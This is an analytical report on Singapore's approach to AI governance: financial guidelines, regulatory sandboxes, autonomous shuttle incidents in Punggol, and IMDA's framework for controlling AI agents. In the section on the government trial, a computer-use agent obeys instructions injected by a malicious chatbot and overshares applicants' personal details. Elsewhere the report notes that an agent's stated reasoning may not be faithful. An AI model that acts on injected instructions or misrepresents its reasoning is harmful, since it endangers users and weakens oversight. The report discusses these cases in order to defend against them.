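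Singapore could still make a few duties compulsory without copying the whole Act. The strongest candidates are telling people when AI has played a large part in a serious decision about them, and reporting serious incidents to a regulator. Companies have good reasons to avoid both if their competitors do. Methods for testing a model change much faster, so they could stay in guidance.

### MAS and the financial sector

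Rules for financial firms are moving towards firmer requirements. MAS, the central bank, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, a few months before the first edition of the PDPC's framework. MAS reviewed how major banks were using AI in 2024 and consulted on new guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026. In March 2026 a consortium of 24 financial firms and others produced a practical handbook, according to Digital Policy Alert's record of the policy's progress, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

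MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises the main expectations: clear accountability for AI risks, controls throughout a system's life, management of third-party AI, and effort in proportion to the risk.

Under the MAS guidelines, a bank that buys a fraud detector from a software company remains accountable for it, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. This gives the bank a reason to demand test results before it signs the contract, and the supplier a reason to produce them. The guidelines could therefore affect companies that MAS does not regulate.

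A bank does not commit an offence merely by departing from the guidelines, but MAS can take poor compliance into account when it judges how risky the bank is. A retailer that ignores the PDPC's advice has no comparable supervisor.

MAS first proposed a 12-month transition period for firms, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The final version keeps that period for oversight and risk management, which firms must have in place from 7 October 2027. Firms have until 7 October 2028, nearly ten years after the first principles, to put in place controls over the life of each system. Benicia Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents.

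A gradual approach suits an ordinary credit-scoring model, which banks have used for years and know how to test. It is riskier for agents, because banks could adopt them widely before the full controls apply.

### Pressure for binding rules

Members of parliament have repeatedly asked when the government will go beyond voluntary guidance. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim asked what would lead it to turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving, and did not say what would prompt the change.

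The ministry was more specific in its July answer to Alex Yeo, saying that the need for regulation depends on how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It cited a law against digitally manipulated content about election candidates, which Parliament passed because existing measures were inadequate. The government is therefore willing to legislate quickly against a narrow and visible harm. When Cai asked in August about compulsory requirements for high-consequence uses of agents, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer. In September MDDI (2026) did the same when Cassandra Lee asked about compulsory disclosures for sensitive uses of chatbots, for which IMDA had just issued voluntary guidelines.

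Officials' language has since become a little firmer. On 17 September Josephine Teo, the digital minister, compared AI with civil aviation, which she said has hundreds if not thousands of standards and regulations to keep passengers safe. She said AI would need similar arrangements "in time to come", but that the safeguards needed more research and testing. On 6 October CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was studying tighter protection as systems grow more autonomous, though this is still far from introducing a bill.

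Aviation regulators learn a lot from accidents and near misses because airlines have to report them. Singapore's officials need similar information to apply the country's test for regulating AI, which requires them to judge whether existing measures are working. They will not get it from a voluntary scheme whose information comes mainly from successful companies. If the government wants to wait for evidence before it legislates more widely, it should first require companies to report serious AI incidents.

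## Regulatory sandboxes for finance, vehicles, health and AI

A regulatory sandbox, unlike voluntary guidance, requires a firm to show officials how its product performs in return for permission to run it. Singapore has used sandboxes for financial services since 2016, for self-driving vehicles since 2017 and for telemedicine since 2018. IMDA also calls a scheme for testing AI a sandbox, although Singapore has no general AI law for the scheme to relax.

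### From application to exit

Suppose a start-up wants foreign workers to be able to send money home through a chat app. It has little capital and no track record, so it cannot get an ordinary remittance licence. In a sandbox run by MAS, the central bank, it would go through five steps:

1. The firm applies, explaining what is new about its service, what it wants to find out and which rules stand in its way.
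2. MAS decides which rules to relax. Its original guidelines from 2016 let it relax requirements such as minimum capital, management experience and track record, but not the rules on customer confidentiality, honest management, customers' money or money laundering.
3. MAS sets limits, which might be 500 customers, S$300 per transfer and nine months.
4. The firm tells its customers that the service is a trial, and reports to MAS while the trial runs.
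5. If the trial succeeds and the firm can now meet the full rules, it gets a licence. Otherwise it asks for more time, or closes the service and pays back what it owes.

The limits make the relaxed rules acceptable. If the start-up collapsed with one transfer from every customer still in progress, customers would lose at most S$150,000, and MAS could calculate this before the trial began. But the calculation is only reliable if the firm is truthful about how many customers it has, which is one reason to keep the rules on honesty.

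### The financial sandboxes

Both start-ups and established financial institutions can apply for the MAS sandbox, according to *Fintech 2025*, a guide for lawyers (Pereire and Lin, 2025). MAS received more than 30 applications between June 2016 and late 2017. Ong Ye Kung, a government minister, said half of the applicants had not needed the sandbox, OpenGov Asia reported, and MAS told those firms to go ahead without it. Many applicants, then, only needed a clear answer from the regulator about the rules.

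The first company to graduate from the sandbox was PolicyPal, whose app lets customers buy and manage insurance. It left in August 2017 as a licensed insurance broker, according to Fintech News Singapore.

MAS originally designed each sandbox around one firm, which took time. In 2019 it added Sandbox Express, which has standard conditions for insurance brokers, remittance businesses and some market operators. A trial can last up to nine months, and the firm must inform customers clearly and send MAS progress reports, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches Sandbox Express for faster market testing*. Under its *Sandbox Express Guidelines* (2020), MAS has 21 days to decide on a complete application or move a complicated one to the ordinary sandbox. It can withdraw its approval at any time. It publishes each firm's name and the dates of its trial, so customers can check whether a firm has permission.

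BondEvalue used Sandbox Express to test an exchange where people can buy bonds in smaller amounts than usual. When the company began working on the idea in 2016, no existing framework fitted it, according to *BondEvalue*, a profile by EDB, Singapore's investment promotion agency.

A third variant, Sandbox Plus, took effect on 1 January 2022. MAS's *Monetary Authority of Singapore enhances FinTech Regulatory Sandbox* promised firms "more effective one-stop assistance". By October 2025, MAS had not approved any applicants, because most applications used technology that already existed in Singapore.

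MAS had accepted 19 firms into its sandbox since 2016, according to its *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question* (2025), which answered opposition member He Ting Ru. Fifteen had graduated and obtained licences, and one of those had since ceased operations. The other four had either not finished or left without a licence. The median wait for a decision was about three months, including the time applicants took to answer MAS's questions.

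Nineteen firms in nine years is about two a year. MAS can probably supervise such a small group closely, but a regulator could not give the same attention to thousands of companies wanting to try AI agents. It would need standard conditions like those of Sandbox Express, and a way to identify applicants that needed closer supervision.

MAS does not appear to have published how many customers complained or lost money during the trials, or what it learned from them about the rules it had relaxed. Outsiders can therefore see that most of the firms got licences, but not whether the limits protected customers.

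### The selection problem

The graduation rate of 15 out of 19 does not by itself show how much the sandbox helped, because MAS picked firms that looked promising, and some would have succeeded without its help. If 14 of 19 equally promising firms outside the sandbox had also obtained licences, the sandbox would have made a difference to about one firm. Solving this selection problem requires a fair comparison group.

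*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) examines the UK's financial sandbox. The British regulator admitted firms in successive groups, so the researchers could compare firms that had already entered with firms that had not. Entry increased a firm's probability of raising any capital by about 50 per cent, and the amount it raised by about 15 per cent. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive.

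This is much better evidence than a graduation rate, but selection may still explain part of the result, since the firms most ready to attract investors could also have been the first to apply. The researchers think the sandbox helped partly because investors learned more about the firms. If so, some of the money may have come from investors who would otherwise have backed firms outside the sandbox, and the benefit to the whole industry would be smaller than 15 per cent.

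Funding also doesn't measure safety, because a regulator could admit reckless firms to a sandbox and help them raise money while leaving customers worse off. To find out whether sandboxes make products safer, researchers would have to compare complaints, losses or accidents between similar products that went to market with and without a trial.

### Getting a self-driving vehicle onto the road

Singapore has tied permission to performance most closely in transport. The One-North business district hosted early trials of driverless vehicles on public roads from 2015. It is now part of a larger test area, where trials have run since 2019, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore to pilot driverless public buses from mid-2026* (2025).

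Ordinary traffic law assumes that a vehicle has a human driver. The legal basis for the trials is therefore a sandbox under the Road Traffic Act and 2017 rules for autonomous vehicles, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Strengthening Safety and Handover Protocols for Deployment of Self-Driving Shuttle Buses*. Operators must have liability insurance covering death and injury to other people. They must also send the Land Transport Authority (LTA) data from each vehicle's black box every day, according to AA Highway's *Hands Off the Wheel*.

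Before a vehicle goes on public roads, it has to pass a test by CETRAN, an autonomous vehicle research centre at Nanyang Technological University. *Punggol Autonomous Shuttle Services*, a page on the enthusiasts' website Land Transport Guru, calls this test Milestone One. The company also submits a plan for its safety operator, the person on board who can take control. The plan has to set out when the operator should take over or brake, and what happens after an incident. LTA and CETRAN evaluate the plan together.

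After that, LTA allows more people on board in stages. The vehicles first drive without passengers so that the company can adjust them to local roads and the operators can learn how they behave. Invited residents then ride for free and give feedback, and eventually anyone can ride. LTA also assesses in two stages whether vehicles are ready for deployment. In May 2026 Alex Yeo, a member of parliament, asked whether this assessment contained specific, measurable standards, and the ministry answered in *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026).

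The government aims to introduce a bill specifically for autonomous vehicles in 2027, according to Berita Harian's *Kenderaan Berautonomi* (2026). By then the rules for trials will be ten years old. The wait has given officials time to learn, and few people could have written a good permanent law in 2017. But long-term questions, such as who is liable when no human is driving, become more urgent once the public can ride in these vehicles.

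### The Punggol shuttles

Punggol, a residential town in north-eastern Singapore, has three autonomous shuttle routes. The ride-hailing company Grab runs two of them with vehicles from WeRide, and the transport company ComfortDelGro runs the third with vehicles from Pony.ai, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Who operates the autonomous shuttles in Punggol?*. Invited residents began riding on one of Grab's routes on 12 January 2026, and both Grab routes opened to everyone on 1 April.

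Rides were still free in July, although LTA's *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides* (2026) gave an expected flat fare of S$4 from the middle of the year. Passengers had told LTA that they wanted to choose their own stops and take more direct routes, so Grab planned an on-demand service and postponed fares until it opened. Grab expected to open the service to the public gradually in the fourth quarter, according to CNA's *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol* (2026).

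More than 11,500 people had ridden the shuttles by 12 July. LTA's *Service Enhancements to Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol* (2026) reports that 99 per cent of about 900 respondents to an LTA survey that month said they had felt safe and would recommend the ride. This is encouraging about comfort, but the respondents had all chosen to ride, and the survey left out the pedestrians and cyclists whom a shuttle might hit.

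On 4 December LTA published the first of its quarterly reports on autonomous vehicles. Singapore had 30 vehicles with approval to operate, 24 for passengers and six for work such as deliveries. In the first nine months of 2026 they travelled about 189,300 km and gave 35,600 passenger rides, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). Grab's shuttles covered 123,000 km of this and ComfortDelGro's 54,500 km.

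LTA also described seven incidents between July and 3 December, none of which caused injuries. It found the autonomous vehicle not at fault in two and was working with the companies to correct problems in the other five. Two of the seven involved breaches of traffic rules (Lim, 2026, *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report*). The incident count and the distance travelled cover different periods, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful incident rate.

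Publishing incidents that injured nobody is good practice, and Singapore's voluntary AI framework has no equivalent. How journalists and companies use the figures also matters. The journalist Wong (2026) reported "zero accidents" in *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, but this can be true only of the passenger rides, because a shuttle hit a divider during a road test in January.

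### A harmful intervention and a useful one

The January collision involved a ComfortDelGro shuttle on Edgedale Plains, a street in Punggol. The shuttle detected an object beside the road and began moving into the next lane as a precaution. The safety officer on board saw no obvious reason for the lane change and took over, and the shuttle hit the divider. LTA and ComfortDelGro simulated the incident and concluded that the shuttle would probably have changed lanes safely if the officer had not taken over (LTA, 2026).

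ComfortDelGro had an interest in clearing the technology it had chosen, so an outside review of the simulation would have been reassuring. Still, the conclusion is plausible, and it does not mean the officer was careless. To someone on board, a shuttle swerving because it has detected an object looks much like one swerving because of a fault. The officer had a moment to decide and seems to have had no way to tell the difference.

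LTA stopped ComfortDelGro's road tests while it reviewed the incident and let them resume on 30 January, according to Mothership's *Punggol self-driving shuttle bus hit road divider due to safety officer intervention* (2026). The transport ministry concluded in *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol* (2026) that safety officers need time to get used to how the vehicles behave. Drivers in Singapore normally sit on the right, but some operators also have to learn to drive from the left-hand seat, as CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) describes.

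Training will help, but better information might help more. If a screen had shown the officer the object that the shuttle was avoiding, the officer would have had less reason to grab the wheel. An employee who supervises an AI agent also needs to see the reason for its actions. If the agent cancels an order because the supplier is on a fraud list, an employee who sees only the cancellation may reverse it.

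A safety operator's intervention probably helped when a Grab shuttle nearly hit a schoolgirl at about 8.11 a.m. on 5 November. The shuttle was turning left at a green light when she stepped off the kerb in front of it, and a woman nearby pulled her back. The operator took over to brake and steer away, according to the Machine Record's *A Grab autonomous vehicle nearly struck a schoolgirl*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents. *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026) reports that the shuttle did not stop before the crossing in a video, which had more than 260,000 views by the next day.

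LTA told Grab to stop testing at similar junctions while it investigated, but did not close the whole service. The sandbox had the advantage of letting LTA withdraw only the part of the permission that the incident had called into question. A regulator that can only allow or ban a product may hesitate to act after a near miss, because a ban would be out of proportion.

The shuttle was trying out a new route for the on-demand service, according to CNA's *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss* (2026). Thousands of safe rides on the old routes were limited evidence of how the shuttle would handle a junction it had not used before. Similarly, an AI agent's good record with its old tools is limited evidence of how it will use a new one.

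CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) reports that parents of young children in Punggol were particularly worried after this near miss and another, but that residents were open to the trials continuing.

After the January collision, Melvin Yong, a member of parliament, asked whether investigators could tell a system fault from a human error, and how the government would protect the workers who supervise these vehicles. The ministry replied in *Spotting System Faults in AVs, and Strengthening Investigation and Accountability Frameworks* (2026) that LTA investigates such incidents with the Traffic Police and the fleet operators. The companies have to take part because they understand the equipment, but a company may prefer blaming its employee to grounding its fleet.

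The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau investigates railway incidents to prevent accidents and does not assign blame, according to a minister's reply in the Workers' Party's *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions* (2025). Similar investigations of shuttle incidents would make it easier for a safety officer to admit a mistake.

### When the operator can leave

Under the plan in LTA's *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol*, safety operators will stay on board the shuttles at all times, even after passengers start paying. Employing an operator for every vehicle is expensive, so companies will want to remove the operators eventually.

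In January 2025, the Land Transport Authority (LTA) invited bids to run six driverless buses on two public routes. The winner would have had to run the buses for at least six months to show that the self-driving system and the remote controls were reliable. After that, a remote operator could have taken over supervision. If the buses performed well, LTA might also have bought up to 14 more and added two routes.

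In October 2026 LTA dropped the plan and said it was exploring smaller trials, according to AsiaOne's *LTA drops plan to trial driverless buses on 2 SBS Transit routes* (2026). As with the lampposts, the government was willing to give up a prominent project. The cancelled trial will not show whether six months is long enough.

Six months is a minimum, but the distance the buses drive in that time matters more to a safety claim, as the shuttles' record shows. If autonomous vehicles injured someone at random once every 63,000 km on average, the chance of driving 189,300 km without an injury would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. A clean record over that distance is therefore good evidence against a much higher injury rate, but weak evidence against a lower one. Human drivers usually go much further than 63,000 km between accidents that injure someone, so this record does not yet show that the vehicles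 are as safe as human drivers.

The record also reflects the combined performance of the vehicles and their safety operators. If an operator prevents a collision, the vehicle's record stays clean even though it might have hit someone on its own. To decide whether operators can leave the vehicles, LTA needs to know how often they took over and what would have happened if they had not. It could use the black-box data to simulate each case, as it did after the January collision. An unnecessary takeover, like the one in January, should not count against the vehicle, but one that prevents a collision should count almost as heavily as a crash.

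Moving the operator to a control room creates new problems, because a remote operator depends on a network connection and may watch several vehicles at once. If the connection fails, the vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself. A trial with an operator on board tests this only if the company deliberately cuts the connection.

### Telemedicine and the move to a licence

The health ministry opened a sandbox for telemedicine in 2018. At the time, Singapore licensed clinics by their premises, which made little sense for doctors who saw patients by video. The ministry worked with a group of providers to learn about the risks, such as diagnosing a patient the doctor cannot physically examine. It then brought remote consultations under the Healthcare Services Act, which licenses services instead of buildings. Since June 2023, clinics have needed approval to offer remote consultations.

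A sandbox should end like this, with general rules that also bind firms that never took part. The rules soon proved necessary, as the ministry found in 2024 that one provider, MaNaDr Clinic, had held more than 100,000 video consultations of a minute or less in one month. It revoked the clinic's licence that December.

A small trial was unlikely to reveal this problem. Providers in a sandbox know that officials are watching, and they have too few patients to make much money from very short consultations. Some harms appear only when a product is widespread and profitable, so a regulator still needs data and powers after the trial ends.

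### Testing other companies' AI

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025, after a pilot earlier that year in which they matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each organisation supplied a working application, such as a chatbot or a tool that summarises documents, and the testing firm tested whether it was safe and reliable in that setting. The sandbox provides outside testers who can design a test around one product, which AI Verify, the government-backed testing software, does not.

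The foundation's report on the pilot mostly covered how to test. Organisations rarely had suitable test data, so testers often had to create it. Checking only the final answer could miss the step at which an application had gone wrong. Testers could use another language model to grade thousands of answers, but people had to check that its grades were sound. These lessons are more useful to future testers than to members of the public who want to know how many of the applications had serious faults.

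The scheme has since expanded to include agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test by Knovel, a Singaporean AI company, of an agent that the property developer City Developments uses internally. Knovel checked whether the agent would reveal information to employees who had no right to see it, using 28 combinations of seven user accounts and four domains of information.

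Suppose one account in the grid belongs to a sales manager and one domain is salaries. The agent should refuse if the manager asks what a colleague earns. A good tester would then try indirect requests, such as asking for the average pay of a two-person team that includes the manager. The tester would also check that someone in the payroll department gets an answer, because an agent that refuses everyone is useless even though it leaks nothing.

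Such a grid shows the company exactly what the tester covered. If the company later connects the agent to a fifth domain, such as legal files, it has seven new combinations to test. But the grid covers only one kind of harm, so an agent could pass all 28 checks and still delete the wrong file.

Participation is voluntary, so the selection problem applies here too, and good results would say little about agents elsewhere.

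### Keeping an agent inside its limits

Programmers also use the word "sandbox", but for something stricter than a regulatory trial. IMDA uses it in this sense for tools that cannot affect any other system. For example, an agent could practise issuing refunds in a copy of a shop's database without moving any money. Like testing a shuttle on a closed track, this is a sensible way to start, but the agent eventually has to work with real customers.

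The comparison with vehicles weakens at that point. LTA can limit a shuttle to certain streets, and anyone can see if it leaves them. There were only 24 passenger vehicles, all in a small country, and the shuttles had operators on board. A software company can start thousands of copies of an agent within hours. If 10,000 customers each give the agent ten tasks a day and it makes a harmful mistake in one task out of 1,000, it will make 100 harmful mistakes a day. Shuttles that run the same software can also share a fault, but their number cannot grow as quickly.

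Permissions limit what an AI agent can do, much as a vehicle trial limits a self-driving car to certain streets, and they can work well if someone sets them carefully. If a bank limits each of an agent's payments to S$50, the agent could still lose S$50,000 by making 1,000 payments, so the bank also needs a limit on the daily total. Permissions are harder to define for a computer-use agent, which operates a computer and browser as a person would and can reach any website its user can, unless the company blocks the site. Google and the Singapore government have tested agents of this kind.

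A more basic difficulty is that AI agents can be copied. LTA can order Grab to keep its shuttles off the road. But if a company releases an agent that people can download, a user can run it outside any trial, with different tools and no spending limit. The regulator could order the company to stop distributing the agent, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

Regulators could reduce this problem by also building limits into the systems an agent acts on. A bank can refuse a payment above the limit whichever copy of the agent requests it, and a hospital can refuse to open a patient's record to any software without permission. This works only if the bank or hospital can tell that the request comes from an agent, and an agent that logs in with its user's password looks like the user.

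Trial evidence also becomes outdated when the software changes. Replacing the model inside an agent can change how the agent behaves, even if its name and permissions stay the same. A sandbox for agents should therefore specify which changes require a new test, and how much of its previous freedom an agent keeps until it passes. IMDA recommends that companies release agents gradually and keep monitoring them, because testing cannot anticipate every risk. In a sandbox, a regulator could make this a condition of permission, and could restrict an agent after a near miss, as LTA did with Grab.

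## Rules for AI agents: permissions, human approval and identity

IMDA published its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it about four months later. Version 1.5 came out on 20 May, and IMDA updated it again on 5 June. It used feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies in which companies describe how they control their own agents. Like the earlier editions for other kinds of AI, the framework is voluntary. IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them, and divides its advice into four dimensions:

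- assessing the risks early and limiting what the agent can do
- making people accountable for the agent and able to oversee it
- using technical controls, testing and monitoring
- giving users the information and training to use the agent responsibly

### How risky an agent is

Under the 2020 edition, an organisation estimates how likely a wrong decision is and how much harm it would do. Both are harder to estimate for an agent, which chooses some of its own steps, so IMDA distinguishes between the agent's action-space and its autonomy.

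IMDA's examples are agents that work on software. One can search and read any file by itself, but cannot change anything or connect to outside systems. It has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. Another can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step, so it has a large action-space and little autonomy. The read-only agent is fairly harmless even unsupervised, but the safety of the other agent depends on the person who approves its steps.

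IMDA also lists factors that affect how much harm an agent could do or how likely it is to go wrong.

| Factor | Mainly affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Harm | Summarising internal meetings | Making financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Harm | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Scope of actions | Harm | Reading a database | Changing it |
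| Reversibility | Harm | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the company |
| External systems | Both | Internal tools | The open web |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Listing action points from a transcript | Applying a subtle data-sharing policy |
| Supplier | Likelihood | The company's own developers | A vendor that discloses little |
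| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents deciding together |

Access to external systems creates two risks. An agent that can reach the web can disrupt other people's systems, and it can read a page where an attacker has planted instructions for it.

IMDA gives no weights or cut-off points, so two firms could assess the same agent and reach different conclusions. Dayos, a Singaporean company that automates office work, worked out its own procedure for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

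| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Proposes a solution and acts once the user confirms; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between programs | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Software releases, security changes | Nothing, because staff do this work |

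Keeping the agent away from a tenth of the requests is sensible. But Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, and some aren't. If a thief poses as an employee and gets the agent to reset a password, an engineer can reset it again, but the thief will still have any files copied in the meantime. A later audit would discover the theft too late to prevent it.

Dayos also sells the platform its agent runs on. It reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but does not report how often the agent made mistakes.

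### Access limits and written instructions

To keep an agent out of its salary records, a company can either tell the agent not to open them or deny it access. IMDA strongly prefers denying access. An agent may forget an instruction, and an attacker may bypass it. Users also word instructions differently, while an access limit works the same way for all of them. For the same reasons, if an agent must check each invoice before paying it, the company should build that order into the software instead of relying on the agent to follow it.

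Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has some of the strictest controls in the case studies for the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Salaries and bank details stay in a sealed-off part of the hardware, and the agent receives only reference numbers. The hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and records any that it does not allow.

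An attacker who tricks this agent into revealing its data will not learn anyone's salary, because the agent never had that information. The limits are less useful against a mistake that stays within them. If an employee submits a false taxi receipt below the cap, the credential allows the payment, and the company depends on the agent or a person to notice.

Fixed rules cannot cover every risk. Harmful content, for example, can take too many forms to list in advance, so IMDA accepts that another AI model may be the best way to detect it. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review.

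IMDA applied this advice in May 2026 to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps such as Telegram. OpenClaw's makers launched it with few security controls. IMDA advises organisations to keep it away from sensitive data and financial transactions, and to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. It also tells them to test the limits before deployment by attempting forbidden actions.

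One of IMDA's own case studies fits poorly with this advice. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives them access to as much information as possible. This access lets them coordinate teams, for instance by warning engineers that an upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign, but an attacker who gained control of one agent might learn a great deal about the company.

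Stability is more careful with the agent that talks to outsiders. That agent has a separate memory, and employees check messages before it reads them. IMDA generally advises giving each agent only the access it needs, but does not comment on how Stability's internal agents differ from this advice.

### When a person must approve

IMDA describes several levels of human involvement, from approving every action to auditing the agent's work afterwards. It recommends human approval before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as changing sensitive data, making a payment or permanently deleting a file. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a review, for example when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users can add their own limits, such as requiring their approval for any purchase above a certain price.

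In a May 2026 reply to Sylvia Lim, an opposition member of parliament, MDDI said organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions happen without human review, though this is still only advice. In July, Alex Yeo asked whether the government would make human oversight compulsory for fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as those about jobs. MDDI did not commit to this in its reply.

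The amount of review grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents and each takes 40 actions a day. If 5 per cent of those 40,000 actions need approval, staff must make 2,000 decisions a day. At a minute each, that takes about 33 hours. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day will make 360 decisions, so the company needs six reviewers. If a proper review takes five minutes, it needs 28.

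Managers will be tempted to get through the requests faster. At ten seconds each, one person could finish all 2,000 in under six hours, but would have little chance of understanding them.

Suppose one request in 200 is harmful. The reviewers will receive ten harmful requests a day, and if they catch eight, two will go ahead with a person's approval. The other 38,000 actions get no review. If one in 5,000 is harmful, they add between seven and eight harmful actions a day. These should be less serious if the company has chosen its checkpoints well, but human approval will not prevent them. IMDA therefore also recommends automatic monitoring, with alerts for events such as attempts to access a forbidden system.

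### Whether reviewers are paying attention

Automation bias is a particular danger here because most requests will be fine. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposed action, and how long they take to decide. A low override rate may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping requests, and short response times may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

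Both measures are easy to misread. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.5 per cent of requests, so a low override rate could also mean that the agent is reliable. Setting a target for rejections would encourage staff to reject harmless requests.

The company could learn more by adding some harmful requests that it has made safe to approve, as the hospital could do with its nurses. If it plants 50 in a month and reviewers approve 20, they are missing about 40 per cent of that kind of error. IMDA's suggested audit measures do not include such a test, and neither its framework nor the companies in its case studies give a figure for how often people catch agents' mistakes. This is a serious gap, since companies need that figure to decide how much they can rely on approval.

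Clear requests help reviewers decide. IMDA recommends a short description that states the risk, instead of pages of logs, and suggests asking for a written reason before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, explains complicated commands in plain language. It might tell the user that a command will copy a database without changing it. This helps users who cannot read the command, but if the same model writes the command and the explanation, both may contain the same mistake.

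IMDA also warns, citing research by the AI company Anthropic, that an agent's written reasoning may not be a faithful account of why it acted. Reviewers therefore need facts they can check themselves, such as a link to the record the agent based its request on.

Reviewers also need to understand the work they check. A marketing manager who asks an agent to write a program may be unable to tell whether the code is secure. As agents do more junior tasks, fewer employees may learn a job well enough to check an agent's work or take over when it fails. IMDA recommends that companies identify the core skills of each job and keep giving staff practice in them.

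### Refusing when nobody answers

IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action by default when the approval process fails, including when the agent cannot reach a supervisor or tries something new for which the company has no approval policy. Without this rule, a payment requested at 3 a.m. might go through because no one was awake to review it.

Refusal can also do harm if it interrupts a task. Suppose an agent moving a customer to a new insurance policy cancels the old one, then asks for approval to start the new one. If nobody answers, the customer has no insurance. The company should make the agent get approval for the whole sequence before its first irreversible step.

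The company also needs enough reviewers on duty, because employees whose agents keep stalling will press for looser rules.

### Agents inside the government

When the agent framework launched in January, digital minister Josephine Teo advised starting with uses that are "not very high risk" and building confidence over time, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). GovTech has taken a similar approach with coding agents. It gave employees Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, staff could use the agents only on lower-risk systems, and the agents could not connect to external tools through the usual protocol.

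The second phase was beginning when IMDA published version 1.5. GovTech planned to extend the agents to developers at other agencies and later to contractors. It also planned to let the agents connect to approved tools, starting with the design program Figma. GovTech's own developers would get these connections before the rest of the government, so it could watch for problems in a smaller group.

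GovTech also reduced the number of approvals because developers found constant requests tiring. It let them run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where some commands no longer need permission. This may well be safer than asking tired developers to approve request after request, provided the sandbox has no gaps. GovTech mentions early trouble with network settings but gives no count of mistakes or security incidents.

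Google, GovTech, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency ran a separate trial of computer-use agents. They tried using the agents to check government digital services for faults, test the safety of chatbots and help people apply for social assistance.

In the social assistance test, the agent received personal details, only some of which the application required. In a significant number of cases, it included the unnecessary ones. Someone applying for help with rent, for example, might not want the agency to learn about a relative's illness. The agent's recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the unnecessary details as relevant and sometimes treated every detail as required.

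The chatbot test revealed a security problem. When the testers had a malicious chatbot put harmful instructions in its replies, the agent sometimes obeyed and opened arbitrary web addresses.

IMDA suggests a list of permitted websites as one way to prevent this. A fixed rule against oversharing is harder to write because the relevant details differ between applications. For oversharing, IMDA suggests more specific instructions in the prompt, a kind of control it otherwise trusts less. An agency could instead give the agent only the details that a form requires, but someone would have to sort them first, which is part of the work the agent should save. IMDA's summary gives no percentages for either problem, so readers cannot compare the agent with a human clerk.

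### An identity for each agent

An organisation can hold someone responsible for an agent's action only if it knows which agent acted and for whom. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically. As with Singpass, a name or number alone would not be enough, because another agent could copy it. The organisation should also record whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a user, and keep a central list of its agents and their permissions.

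IMDA would let an organisation link an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Linking it to a department is convenient when staff change jobs, but may leave nobody responsible. If a purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100, the company needs to know which employee should have noticed. A supervising agent cannot take responsibility. IMDA could improve this advice by asking organisations to name a person responsible for every agent, including those that report to another agent.

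People should generally not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A junior accountant who can approve payments up to S$1,000 should not be able to create an agent that approves payments of S$5,000. Most agents should have much less authority than their users. A finance director's scheduling assistant, for example, does not need the director's access to the payroll. Permissions should also expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and an agent should not generally be able to pass them on.

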